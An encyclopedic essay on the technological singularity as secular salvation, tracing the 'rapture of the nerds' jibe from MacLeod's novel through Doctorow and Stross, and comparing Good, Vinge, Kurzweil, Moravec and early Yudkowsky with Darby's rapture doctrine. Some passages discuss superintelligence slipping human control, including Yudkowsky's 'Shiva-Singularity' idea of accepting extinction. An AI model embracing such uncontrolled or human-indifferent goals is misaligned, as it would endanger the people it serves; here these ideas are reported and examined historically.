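# The Technological Singularity as Secular Salvation and the "Rapture of the Nerds" Critique

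## What the singularity and the rapture are

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster or more deeply than people can predict. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and some proponents came to hope that such an intelligence would cure disease, stop ageing and perhaps abolish death. Critics have long replied that this is the Christian story of salvation with machines in God's place, most famously by calling the singularity "the rapture of the nerds".

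The rapture is the belief that, at the end of the age, Christ will suddenly take believers from the earth and give them immortal bodies. John Nelson Darby (1800–82), an Irish Brethren preacher, developed it in the 1830s. It is part of Christian eschatology, the teaching about the last things, but most churches do not hold it. The word "singularity" refers to at least three different theses. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on which of these theses, and which part of eschatology, the speaker has in mind.

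### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that most later versions build on. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the flat statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The passage that made the paper famous is short. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes it at length, and it goes like this:

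1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

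Good thought someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the five steps do not depend on the date.

The third step is plausible but does not necessarily follow. If people managed to build the first such machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. But Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, and building a computer takes whole laboratories, so a machine that surpasses every individual engineer might still not surpass the industry that produced it.

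More depends on the fourth step, because a machine that can improve on itself once need not set off an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the condition for an explosion in his essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", which compares the process to nuclear fission. Suppose each improvement triggers, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. One improvement then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, so in both cases the burst of progress dies away. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until it meets physical constraints. Good's steps give a reason to think that *k* is above 0, but not that it is above 1.

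The answer may also depend on what the machines are improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes explosions driven by improvements in software alone, in software and chip technology, and in both of those plus chip production. AI will probably take over the software work first, and that feedback loop is also the fastest, since each cycle means training a new model. Chip production will probably come last, and each cycle there means building new factories. On this account, even if the software loop were too weak to cause an explosion by itself, one could still follow once chip technology was improving too.

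### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's curves

Vinge gave the term "singularity" its current meaning. In an essay he presented in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways this could happen: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

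Vinge expects a break rather than continued progress because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would differ from humans roughly as humans differ from other animals. The human era would then give way to what Vinge calls the Posthuman era, in which humans would no longer be central. He reports that science-fiction writers had already run into an "opaque wall across the future" beyond which they could not extrapolate.

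Vinge lists the physical extinction of the human race among the singularity's possible outcomes, and he thinks a worse one is conceivable, in which humanlike minds survive as components of larger systems. In the best case he describes, people become their own successors and live as long as the universe can be made to last. He has doubts about even this outcome. A mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to grow, and he wonders what fellow-feeling the grown mind could have for the person it started as. Parts of the essay use openly religious language. Vinge also allows that the singularity may never happen. If single neurons compute much more than most researchers assumed, hardware would fall far short of the brain and progress would flatten out.

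The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come in 2045, a date he reaches by extending curves of technological progress. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where many singularity writers have posted, his usual examples are Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. According to a summary of his school on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them.

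The arithmetic behind the point about intuition is sound. A quantity that doubles every two years and stands at 1 today grew by 0.5 over the past two years. A person who expects the same gain every two years will expect it to reach 6 in twenty years, but if the doubling continues, it will reach 1,024. The argument depends on whether the doubling continues and whether the quantity on the graph is the one that matters for intelligence.

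### Three senses, and which of them promises salvation

Yudkowsky's essay is an attempt to stop people from mashing these ideas together. He separates three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- *Accelerating change*, Kurzweil's school. Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up; in the strong version it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision.
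- *The event horizon*, Vinge's school. Minds smarter than ours will make the future weirder than most science fiction; in the strong version nobody can predict anything about it.
- *The intelligence explosion*, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Smarter minds build still smarter minds; in the strong version the chain reaction runs away to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

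Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what Vinge says no one can predict. They are also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace once the designers think at the speed of transistors.

None of the three claims is a promise of salvation by itself. A curve of transistor counts doesn't show who will benefit. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such a promise, since people who cannot know what a superhuman mind will do cannot know that it will be kind. The weaker claim leaves some room for one, because someone who cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, can still be confident that it will win. The intelligence explosion comes closest, because it includes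 an agent powerful enough to save people, and Good tied human survival to it. But he added the condition that the machine be docile, and without that condition the same mechanism leads to the human extinction Vinge described.

The hope of being saved therefore comes from a further belief about what the new intelligence will do for people, and several overlapping groups have held such beliefs. Transhumanists think that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians, a libertarian transhumanist circle that Max More founded in California in the late 1980s, spread singularity ideas through their mailing list. Yudkowsky recalls that their FAQ once defined the singularity less dramatically, as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. A singularitarian expects a singularity and wants to help bring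 it about safely, though the word at first covered anyone who believed in the concept. Many people in these circles have hoped for mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, which would let the person outlive the body.

Yudkowsky also lists a fourth meaning, Apocalyptism, which he attributes to people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, crazy nerds think that some huge nerd thing is about to happen, and it is "geek religion". This annoys him because it contains none of the three theses. His complaint is fair when applied to careless critics, but it does not answer a critic who has read the theses and is asking about the hopes that people attach to them.

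### Darby's rapture

Darby's system is called dispensationalism because it divides history into periods, or dispensations, in each of which God reveals himself and tests humanity. The religion scholar Sean Durbin explains in *Dispensationalism* (2022) that the system rests on a sharp distinction between Israel, God's earthly people, and the church, his heavenly people. Darby held that the biblical prophecies about Israel still concern Jews and the land of Israel, and that the church has not inherited those prophecies.

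According to Christianity Today's *Dispensational Premillennialism* (1999), dispensationalists were convinced that God would not deal with Israel and the church at once, so he had to remove the church, in the rapture, before he could finish his plans for Israel. Earlier Christians who expected a rapture had mostly placed it at the end of the final time of troubles, as part of Christ's return. Darby separated the two events. His tract *The Rapture Of The Saints And The Character Of The Jewish Remnant* puts the meeting of Christ and his saints in the air before the troubles start and before Christ shows himself to the earth. In this account, Christ later returns with the saints.

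The sequence could begin at any moment, on a date that nobody can know, when dead believers rise and living ones go up with them to heaven. Seven years of tribulation follow on earth. CDAMM's *Premillennialism*, an entry in the same dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements as Durbin's, gives the main events: Jews gather in Palestine and resume sacrifices in the Temple, the Antichrist rises and persecutes them along with new Christian converts, and a Russian and Persian army invades Israel. The war ends in the battle of Armageddon, when Christ returns with the raptured church, defeats his enemies and sets up a thousand-year kingdom of peace on earth. The New Testament scholar Darrell Bock writes in *Dispensationalism* that one last outbreak of evil follows, then its final defeat, the judgement, and a new heaven and a new earth. He also notes that some dispensationalists have never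 accepted a rapture before the tribulation.

Premillennialists such as Darby expect Christ to return before the thousand years of Revelation 20 and to found the kingdom himself. Postmillennialists, as CDAMM's *Postmillennialism* defines them, expect people following godly principles to build the thousand-year golden age, and Christ to return at the end of it.

Darby's version gained its largest following in the United States. The Scofield Reference Bible of 1909 printed it as commentary alongside the biblical text. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) tied it to the Cold War, and the *Left Behind* novels of the 1990s and 2000s depicted the world after the believers had gone.

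### Resurrection, heaven and the new earth

The rapture is easy to confuse with older and more widely held Christian beliefs about resurrection and heaven. Resurrection means that the dead will live again in bodies, and Christians who have never heard of Darby expect it. The rapture adds that believers alive on the day will leave the earth without dying. In popular Christianity, the soul goes to heaven after death, whereas in Darby's scheme the raptured believers go there with their bodies and then come back. The Roman Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran, Anglican and Reformed churches have no tradition of a preliminary coming of Christ to take believers to heaven.

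The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright (2001), in *Farewell to the Rapture*, argues that the doctrine rests on a misreading of its main proof text. In 1 Thessalonians 4, Paul writes that living believers will be "snatched up" with the risen dead to meet the Lord in the air. Wright takes this as metaphor, partly borrowed from the visits of emperors. Citizens of a colony would go out to meet the emperor in open country and then escort him into the city. Wright likewise pictures believers meeting Christ in the air and turning round at once to lead him back to a remade earth. On his reading, Paul literally expects what he describes in 1 Corinthians 15 and Philippians 3, that mortal bodies will become deathless. Wright also thinks that the *Left Behind* outlook lets people pollute God's world on the grounds that it will soon be destroyed anyway.

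Wright openly opposes the doctrine, and dispensationalists read the passage literally. But the biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton, in *What about the Intermediate State in 2 Corinthians 5:6-8?*, also concludes that the passage does not teach a rapture to heaven, and he identifies the core hope of the New Testament as the resurrection of the body and a renewed earth. The dispensationalist sequence also ends with a new heaven and a new earth. The two sides disagree about the evacuation beforehand, which is what "rapture" refers to.

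### Five claims in one joke

People who call the singularity the "rapture of the nerds" have meant at least five things by it. These claims are independent of one another. For example, the presence or absence of religious imagery in a forecast does not determine whether the forecast is accurate or useful.

1. Singularity stories resemble the Christian last things in their images, with a sudden break in history, deathless bodies and a world made new.
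2. Belief in the singularity is itself a religion, or does a religion's work for people who think they have none.
3. The forecasts rest on faith and wishful thinking, because the evidence does not support them.
4. The wish to upload the mind or escape biology is a flight from the body, and shows contempt for it.
5. The promise of salvation by technology serves a rich technological elite, whose power and projects it justifies.

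## Where the phrase "rapture of the nerds" came from and how it spread

The best-known version of the "rapture of the nerds" charge began as an insult in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a science-fiction novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. The character who says it is an officer at war with the people she is mocking, and she later learns that she was wrong about them in one important respect. Most people who have used the phrase since then have repeated the insult without the rest of the story.

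### The line in *The Cassini Division*

The novel is set in the twenty-fourth century, long after the people living in space split into two factions. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (2000), a plot summary posted to the Extropians' mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson describes them as "beautiful people", who had lots of sex and wanted to help a struggling Earth, and "outwarder" nerds, who wanted to conquer the universe for their own glory. The Outwarders seized resources, killed many of the others and uploaded more of them as slaves. They took apart one of Jupiter's moons, ran millions of copies of uploaded minds, grew into creatures with the capacity of a million minds each, and built a wormhole. Then they lost themselves in virtual reality, and viruses broadcast from Jupiter wrecked Earth's computers and telecommunications.

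Earth recovered as part of a socialist union of thirty billion people, which uses mechanical computers because the viruses can infect any digital one. The Cassini Division is the military force that keeps whatever the Outwarders have become confined to Jupiter. Its officer Ellen May Ngwethu narrates the book. Allbery's (2023) review, *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, describes her as an anti-AI fanatic who regards anyone except a non-uploaded human as a threat to the species. Her society also believes that uploads are only machines, with no inner life worth considering. So when she says "the Rapture for nerds", she is mocking the nerds both for thinking they were going to heaven and because, in her view, none of them survived to reach it.

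She is wrong about that. She spends part of the story as an upload herself and finds that uploads are conscious after all. Damien Sullivan raises this against people who quote the line as a put-down in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (2005), a post to a science-fiction newsgroup. He points out that the nerds in the book got their Rapture and were conscious when they got it. Another member of the group, Peter Tillman, replied that they were conscious only until Ellen May "zapped them".

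The killing comes after a truce of sorts. By Sullivan's account, the original Outwarders had gone mad, and the Division meets their saner descendants, who agree to stop the viruses and explain how to use the wormhole. The wormhole leads to a colony of anarcho-capitalists, who ignore Earth's warnings and send ships to Jupiter to trade. Viruses from somewhere on the planet take over the ships, giving the Division its justification for destroying every mind there. Publishers Weekly's *The Cassini Division* (1999), a review of the American edition, mentions a space battle fought with comets as weapons.

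MacLeod's version closely parallels Darby's sequence, in which the saints leave and everyone else endures the tribulation. The nerds leave, and Earth is left with plagues and dead computers. Unlike Darby's saints, though, the nerds helped cause the tribulation, and the people they left behind eventually bomb their heaven.

MacLeod makes it hard to say who is in the right. In an enthusiastic review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) says he has no idea whether the heroine is the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass-murderer in history, or both. Hanson took the book more personally, telling the Extropians that "People like us are clearly the bad guys". But he also noticed that MacLeod had conceded their technical claims, since uploading, wormholes and anarcho-capitalism all work in the novel. Hanson reads MacLeod as objecting to the nerds' selfishness, which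 leaves them either navel-gazing or grabbing so much that everyone else unites to kill them.

That is a moral objection to people who can do what they claim. Many people who later borrowed the phrase meant nearly the opposite, that the nerds are deluded and nothing of the kind will happen.

### Who said it first

MacLeod usually gets the credit for the phrase. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* names him as the first to use it, and SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* quotes the line from the 1998 novel. But the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross has suggested an earlier source. In September 2012, he and the Canadian writer Cory Doctorow answered readers' questions about their 2012 novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, on the WELL, an online community. In that discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Stross remarked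 that MacLeod "says he acquired" the phrase elsewhere. Stross could not remember the original source but promised to ask MacLeod again.

The evidence is second-hand and includes a joke about its reliability. Still, Stross knows MacLeod socially and had nothing to gain by denying him credit for the phrase, so he was probably reporting a real conversation. There is no documented use of the exact phrase before 1998, and "elsewhere" could mean a mailing list, a convention or another pub conversation.

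A similar phrase, "techno-rapture", did circulate among the Extropians. *The Singularity*, a page of definitions and links by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, quotes a joke dictionary called *Godling's Glossary*, which defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and as a black hole in the Extropian worldview. The glossary existed by December 1996, when Yudkowsky cited its definition of a transhuman, but the compiler may have added the Techno-Rapture entry later. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, a book review in the business magazine *Red Herring*, also reports that the Extropians themselves joked about "the technorapture", meaning the point, some time before the end of the 2030s, when exponential trends would make life very strange.

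So the comparison with the rapture was an in-joke among people who half expected the Singularity, and it may have been one before MacLeod wrote his novel. Some people in the same circle also compared belief in the Singularity to religion seriously. Yudkowsky mentioned the glossary in a thread headed "Singularity-worship", where other subscribers had complained that there is no heaven and there will be no Singularity, and that the concept could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky (1996) answered that his views came from the experience of dealing with minds better than his own, not from the tradition of the Apocalypse, but that he could understand why it looked like religious ecstasy to everybody else.

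MacLeod was close to the milieu he wrote about. His first two novels each won the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award, even though he has Ellen May defend a socialist society. Whether or not he coined the phrase, he brought it to readers outside the mailing lists.

### From a jibe at one faction to a general dismissal

The phrase soon took on a meaning beyond the novel's plot. In the book it is an insult aimed at the Outwarders, who enslaved people and wrecked the Earth. A year later, it was a name for the whole idea of the Singularity. Shalizi's review of September 1999 lists the Singularity among the novel's "Deep Issues" and gives "the Rapture for nerds" in brackets as a synonym. His use of the phrase was not hostile, since he enjoyed the novel so much that he said he wanted to join the Cassini Division when he grew up.

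Mark Williams, in *Red Herring*, took the joke more literally and compared singularity enthusiasts with actual end-time believers. He was reviewing Alex Heard's *Apocalypse Pretty Soon*, a book about such believers in America, together with *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He described the bumper stickers warning that "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless", and the Mississippi cattle breeder whose livestock a visiting rabbi inspected in the hope of finding a perfect red heifer for a rebuilt Temple. He also described people on the internet who put effort into imagining a future that they said nobody could imagine. He thought that for many of them the singularity closely matched a human readiness for religion and apocalypse. He cited some neurological research on religious feeling in general, but no evidence about singularity enthusiasts in particular. He also reported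 a difference that counts against simply equating the two kinds of belief. Most of Heard's subjects were hopeful because they believed that things were getting worse, while the life-extension enthusiasts were hopeful because they believed that things were getting much better.

By 2005 science-fiction readers were getting tired of the theme. Sullivan wrote his post in answer to what he called a "Singularity backlash", after a fellow reader had asked for optimistic near-future stories with "*no Singularity*" in them. Sullivan wanted to know which one. He ranked the meanings from the most extreme to the most sensible:

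- the "Technorapture", in which something grows exponentially for a few hours, everyone on Earth uploads, and perhaps they all vanish from the physical universe;
- a world with copyable minds, practical immortality and an end to scarcity, with or without any superhuman intelligence;
- an intelligence explosion, whether in machines or in enhanced people;
- the difficulty of writing about anybody much cleverer than oneself, which goes back to the editor John Campbell's rejection of a sequel that Vinge had proposed: "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else."

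Sullivan was happy to see people reject the top item on his list. He objected when they rejected the others with it, because some of them, such as selecting embryos for intelligence, require no exotic technology or mystical disappearance. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about "geek religion" two years later. "Rapture" fits the top item well and the bottom one hardly at all, but someone who hears "rapture of the nerds" can't tell which item the speaker means.

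The phrase reached a wider public in several wordings. Doctorow called a 2003 magazine article "The Rapture of the Geeks". In 2008 the American novelist Richard Dooling published a popular non-fiction book titled *Rapture for the Geeks: When AI Outsmarts IQ*, and a Christian website ran an article called "The Rapture of the Nerds". The same year, the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, which included a sceptical piece by the science journalist John Horgan. Another article in the report, *Waiting for the Rapture*, tells readers considering "the creed of the singularitarians" to remember how long people have yearned to escape death. It explains the nickname "rapture of the geeks" by the hope of uploading, since a consciousness that could move from one mechanical body to another would never have to face death, illness, bad food or poor phone reception.

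Here the phrase already carries an argument that Ellen May never makes, that the belief is suspect because the wish behind it is so old. A *New York Times* article, which a reader on the WELL quoted to Stross, went further. It reported that MacLeod "described the idea of the singularity" as the Rapture of the nerds, attributing a fictional officer's opinion to her author. The article followed this with a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that people who predict a very utopian future always predict that it will happen before they die. Next to that remark, the phrase reads as a joke about wishful forecasting. *the rapture of the nerds* (2009), a question-and-answer piece on a New Zealand website, suggests with an "I think" that MacLeod coined the phrase to lampoon "breathless enthusiasm" for uploading, which is at least closer to the novel.

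Silicon Valley critics used the phrase in another way. Silicon Valley Watcher's *is the singularity the elite geeks version of the rapture* compares the two because only a small number of people will be saved, and quotes the British journalist Andrew Orlowski, who sees "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship".

People sometimes used the phrase without making an argument. In *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, one commenter maintained that any better world you enter by transcendence is religious territory, and another recommended MacLeod's novels as an alternative take. Thirteen minutes after the recommendation, somebody posted a comment containing only the words "nerd rapture", which nine other users marked as a favourite.

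### What Doctorow and Stross meant by it

Doctorow and Stross did more than anyone to make "rapture of the nerds" the standard wording. They have never claimed to have invented it, though some readers now credit them with doing so. In a note introducing one of their joint stories, Doctorow and Stross (2006) call it "a title we nicked off of Ken McLeod". At that time it was the title for a pair of linked novellas, *Jury Service* and its sequel, which they later reworked into the novel.

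In the sequel's own joke about the rapture, the geeks go and the people who had been expecting it miss it. Most of humanity has uploaded itself into a "cloudmind" and abandoned the planet. Those who stay behind in America include the devout, who live in sealed houses because a colony of ants has eaten nearly everything else. They take the ants as further proof that the end of the world is near. After "the Geek Rapture" they have plenty to rail against and plenty of fuel and guns, and they are delighted. In the finished novel, Huw, the Welsh central character, only wants to go home. A Michigan Public (2012) review observes that with these two authors it is only a matter of time before somebody uploads him.

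The Los Angeles Review of Books called the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic" in MacLeod and thought that one of the two books under review reused it in that sense. The two novelists described their own views as milder. In the discussion on the WELL, Doctorow said that the book reflects "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and that parts of the singularity story excite him as much as they excite its keenest promoters. Stross, who had published an essay against the singularity the year before, wrote that he would find it kind of cool if the rapture of the nerds happened tomorrow and everybody went off to "AI heaven". He called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", but not an optimist either.

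Doctorow and Stross are sceptical for different reasons. Doctorow thinks the singularity is best understood as a metaphor for present-day anxiety about the speed of technological change, and as a secular, technological version of the old idea that the mind can be separated from the body. He doesn't think it is useful as a literal prediction. Stross has the difficulty that Vinge reported among science-fiction writers, who could not see past the arrival of superhuman minds. Stross preferred to extrapolate ten years ahead. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the world of 2022 already existed in 2012, and that another 18 per cent was in laboratories and on company road maps. He found the remaining 2 per cent interesting.

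He also said that the singularity had by then been in science fiction for 20 to 25 years, long enough for a backlash and then "a more nuanced critical response". He hoped that the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* was part of that response.

*There and Back Again*, a journal article, argues that Stross's *Accelerando* and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* make radical visions of the future seem normal, and so encourage belief in the singularity and in immortality by uploading. Stephens (2015), in the English master's thesis *The Technological Singularity*, argues that Stross, Doctorow and MacLeod treat the singularity as an elastic metaphor to examine, not as a dogma. Both could be right, because a story can examine an idea and still make it familiar.

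The discussion on the WELL provides some evidence about readers, but only from one person, Ted Newcomb. He told the two authors that he had not given the singularity much credence before reading their novel, and that he now had a much deeper appreciation of the forms it could take. He had also come away thinking that plain "humanity 1.0" was the real science fiction. A day later he wrote that he didn't expect a singularity any time soon, if at all.

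## Transcendence in the founding texts of singularity thought

Doctorow and Stross wrote fiction about other people's hopes. Those people's own books and essays are full of gods, souls and transcendence, but also contain many hardware estimates and some frank warnings that everybody may die.

The founding texts use religious wording in three ways. Some of it is decorative, as when a writer calls a machine "godlike" but could have written "very powerful" without changing the claim. Some of it states a prediction about technology, such as that a person will live for a million years, which will turn out true or false whatever words the writer uses. The rest makes a claim about ultimate meaning, such as what life is for or what the universe is heading towards, which no working machine could confirm. A prediction can also be religious, as when Christians say that the dead will rise.

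### Vinge's gods

Vinge is mainly concerned with survival. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicts that the human era will end shortly after people can create superhuman intelligence, and he asks whether they can guide events "so that we may survive". Later in the paper, which a website of Kurzweil's writings reprints as *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge (1993) discusses building rules into a machine, as Isaac Asimov did with his fictional robots. He imagines "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. The universe would then be "filled with benevolent gods", and Vinge adds that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

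Vinge has just argued that this future won't happen, though the passage looks like a promise of heaven when quoted alone. He thinks any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind. The benevolent gods are part of what he calls "the Asimov dream", and a shorter edition of the paper leaves them out. Both editions keep the phrase "godlike slaves", but it is decorative and somewhat ironic. In the best future Vinge can describe, people who chose not to change might be given the *appearance* of being masters of such slaves.

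In the paper, Vinge presents immortality, a life as long as the universe's, as a prediction. For its limits he cites a physics paper by Freeman Dyson on life in an ever-expanding universe and a book on cosmology by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. He also uses the religious word "soul" for the self that a vastly grown mind started as, but "person" would have worked just as well.

Vinge makes his claims about ultimate meaning in the last few paragraphs of "The Coming Technological Singularity". From one angle, he writes, the new era is what people have long dreamed of, endless time in which "we can truly know one another". From another, it is a lot like the worst case he described earlier, in which humanlike minds survive as parts of larger systems. Both descriptions fit because minds that could exchange thoughts at enormous speed could also copy and merge pieces of themselves, making it unclear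 where one person stops and another starts. Vinge thinks our ideas of good and evil would not fit that world because they assume separate, unchanging minds. He hopes that some ethics would survive, and mentions a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributes to I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He admits that most of his friends don't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior party gains.

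Vinge ends the paper with Dyson's remark that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". This definition of God is very thin, since it does not require God to have created anything or to care about anyone. A superintelligence that wiped out the human race would meet it if its mind were beyond our comprehension. Vinge himself does not sound as if he is awaiting deliverance. He writes that he might be more comfortable watching these events "from one thousand years remove" than from twenty.

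### Moravec's robot heirs

Vinge worried about what would become of a person after ages of growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had already described how the person might get out of the body. His *Mind Children* (1988) contains the best-known account of mind uploading:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, and scans the outermost layer of the brain.
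2. It writes a program that behaves as that layer does.
3. The patient presses a button to switch between the real tissue and the program, and reports any difference.
4. When there is none, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.
5. At the end the skull is empty. The surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies, and the program wakes up in a new one.

Moravec's surgery is a prediction about technology, but his claim that the patient survives it is a philosophical premise. He defends it by saying that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material carrying them doesn't matter. The button can't test this premise, because a program that behaves as the tissue did will report that all is well whether the patient has survived or been replaced by a copy. Someone who thinks a person is a living body therefore has no reason to be persuaded. The literary scholar N.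 Katherine Hayles objected to the premise on similar grounds.

Moravec also suggests that the dead might come back. Far-future intelligences with huge computers and very good sensors could work backwards from the traces the past has left and simulate history in enough detail to recreate the people who lived in it. He thinks this might be fun. People would be resurrected without judgement, whether or not they deserved it. This would work only if the present still holds enough information to pick out one past from all the others that could have led to it, which is a demanding condition. Moravec gives no good reason to think that it holds for the thoughts of a medieval farmer.

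The robots are the "mind children" of the title. Moravec expected them to surpass human beings and inherit the future, and he regarded this much as a parent regards a child's success. In *Robot* (1999), subtitled *Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, he predicted four generations of robots, the last reaching human-level reasoning by about 2040. He expected robot industries to support humans in comfort for a while, after which machines and former humans would spread into space and turn its matter into machinery for thinking.

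In the last chapter of *Robot*, Moravec argues that every possible world is as real as any other. A conscious mind can never find itself in a world where it doesn't exist, he reasons, so after death it would go on in some world where, however improbably, it does. This would give everyone an afterlife without any robots. The argument is metaphysical and doesn't depend on the book's predictions about machines.

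### The early Yudkowsky's meaning of life

In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls that a sentence on page 47 of a Vinge collection converted him to the idea of the singularity. He thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he had found his life's work. Within months, aged seventeen, he put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. His notice announcing it, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), promises to show how incomprehensible smarter beings would be and offers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", reaching the singularity as fast as possible.

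The essay opens by asking what happens once AIs are doing the research, if computing speeds double every two years (quoted in Papworth, 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post). In *Nanotechnology*, a letter to someone *Fortune* magazine had interviewed, Yudkowsky (1996) works out an answer using a doubling time of eighteen months. Machines doing the research would still need eighteen months of their own time for each doubling, but they would run twice as fast after each one. On a human clock, the doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, so computing power "goes to infinity" three years after machines match human researchers.

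Yudkowsky estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that the computers of 1996 performed 10¹². Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes nearly seventeen doublings, or about 25 years. Adding the last three years gives his date of "approximately 2025" for the end of human history. The prediction resembles the Book of Revelation, but he showed the calculation behind it, and the date has passed. He also told his correspondent that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because bacteria in a dish never outweigh the world, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

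The "Interim Meaning Of Life" is another matter, and Yudkowsky meant it literally. When the Extropians accused him of worship, Yudkowsky spelled out why he believed that the superhuman minds he called Powers would be ethical:

1. People justify most goals by other goals. You cross the room to fetch a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop an itch.
2. The chain ends in goals that evolution or upbringing put there, and nothing justifies those.
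3. A goal that justified itself would be the meaning of life, and it would hold for everybody, much as a First Cause would.
4. A mind that questions all its goals will look for such a goal and, if the goal can override what its makers built in, will act on it.
5. So if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know, and will not kill us. If they don't, Yudkowsky did not mind, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

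Yudkowsky asked his critic whether his argument was "sufficiently atheist for you". It contains nothing supernatural, but accepting it means entrusting one's life to a higher mind because that mind will know what is good. The argument holds only if such a good exists and if discovering it changes what the mind wants, and Yudkowsky himself left the second point as a condition. He said of his belief that human lives have meaning, "That's not all faith, but the rest is unpublished." No other passage in these early texts goes as far in making the singularity itself the purpose of life.

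A few years later, Yudkowsky's tone was more guarded but no less grand. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000, revised 2001) lists "Apotheosis" (becoming a god) among the principles that singularitarians tend to share, meaning endless growth in mind and life for every human being. He writes that he is working to end death, poverty, cruelty and every other ugliness, "All of it. Permanently." But he adds that this can never be a promise, since superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity. He had once been sure that they would be supremely ethical, but now he thought this only probable and no longer assumed that their ethics would look like kindness or love.

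Yudkowsky's definition also requires that the singularity be a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He distinguishes technology, which works by pressing a button, from magic, which works by chanting a spell. A religious believer may join, but one whose goal is Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". Another defining principle rules out the selfishness of MacLeod's Outwarders, because anyone "in it for the godhood" must believe that godhood is open to everyone else.

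The oddest passage concerns what he calls a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. He suggests that creating superintelligence might still be a goal everyone could share even if it were certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, because dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. Nobody is saved in this version, but it still rests on a claim about ultimate value, that intelligence is worth more than the people who have it.

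### Kurzweil's spiritual machines

The title of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, has probably done much to make the singularity sound religious, but Kurzweil uses "spiritual" in a narrower sense. He treats a spiritual experience as a feeling of going beyond one's ordinary bodily and mortal limits. He predicts that machines will pray, meditate and report having such feelings, and that people will come to believe them.

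The prediction that machines will make such reports is easy to test, but Kurzweil concedes that no objective test can show whether the machines are conscious and feel anything. The word "spiritual" is thus partly decoration and partly a forecast of how people will come to regard machines. At the end of the book he makes a larger claim, that intelligence will eventually be powerful enough to decide whether the universe expands for ever or collapses.

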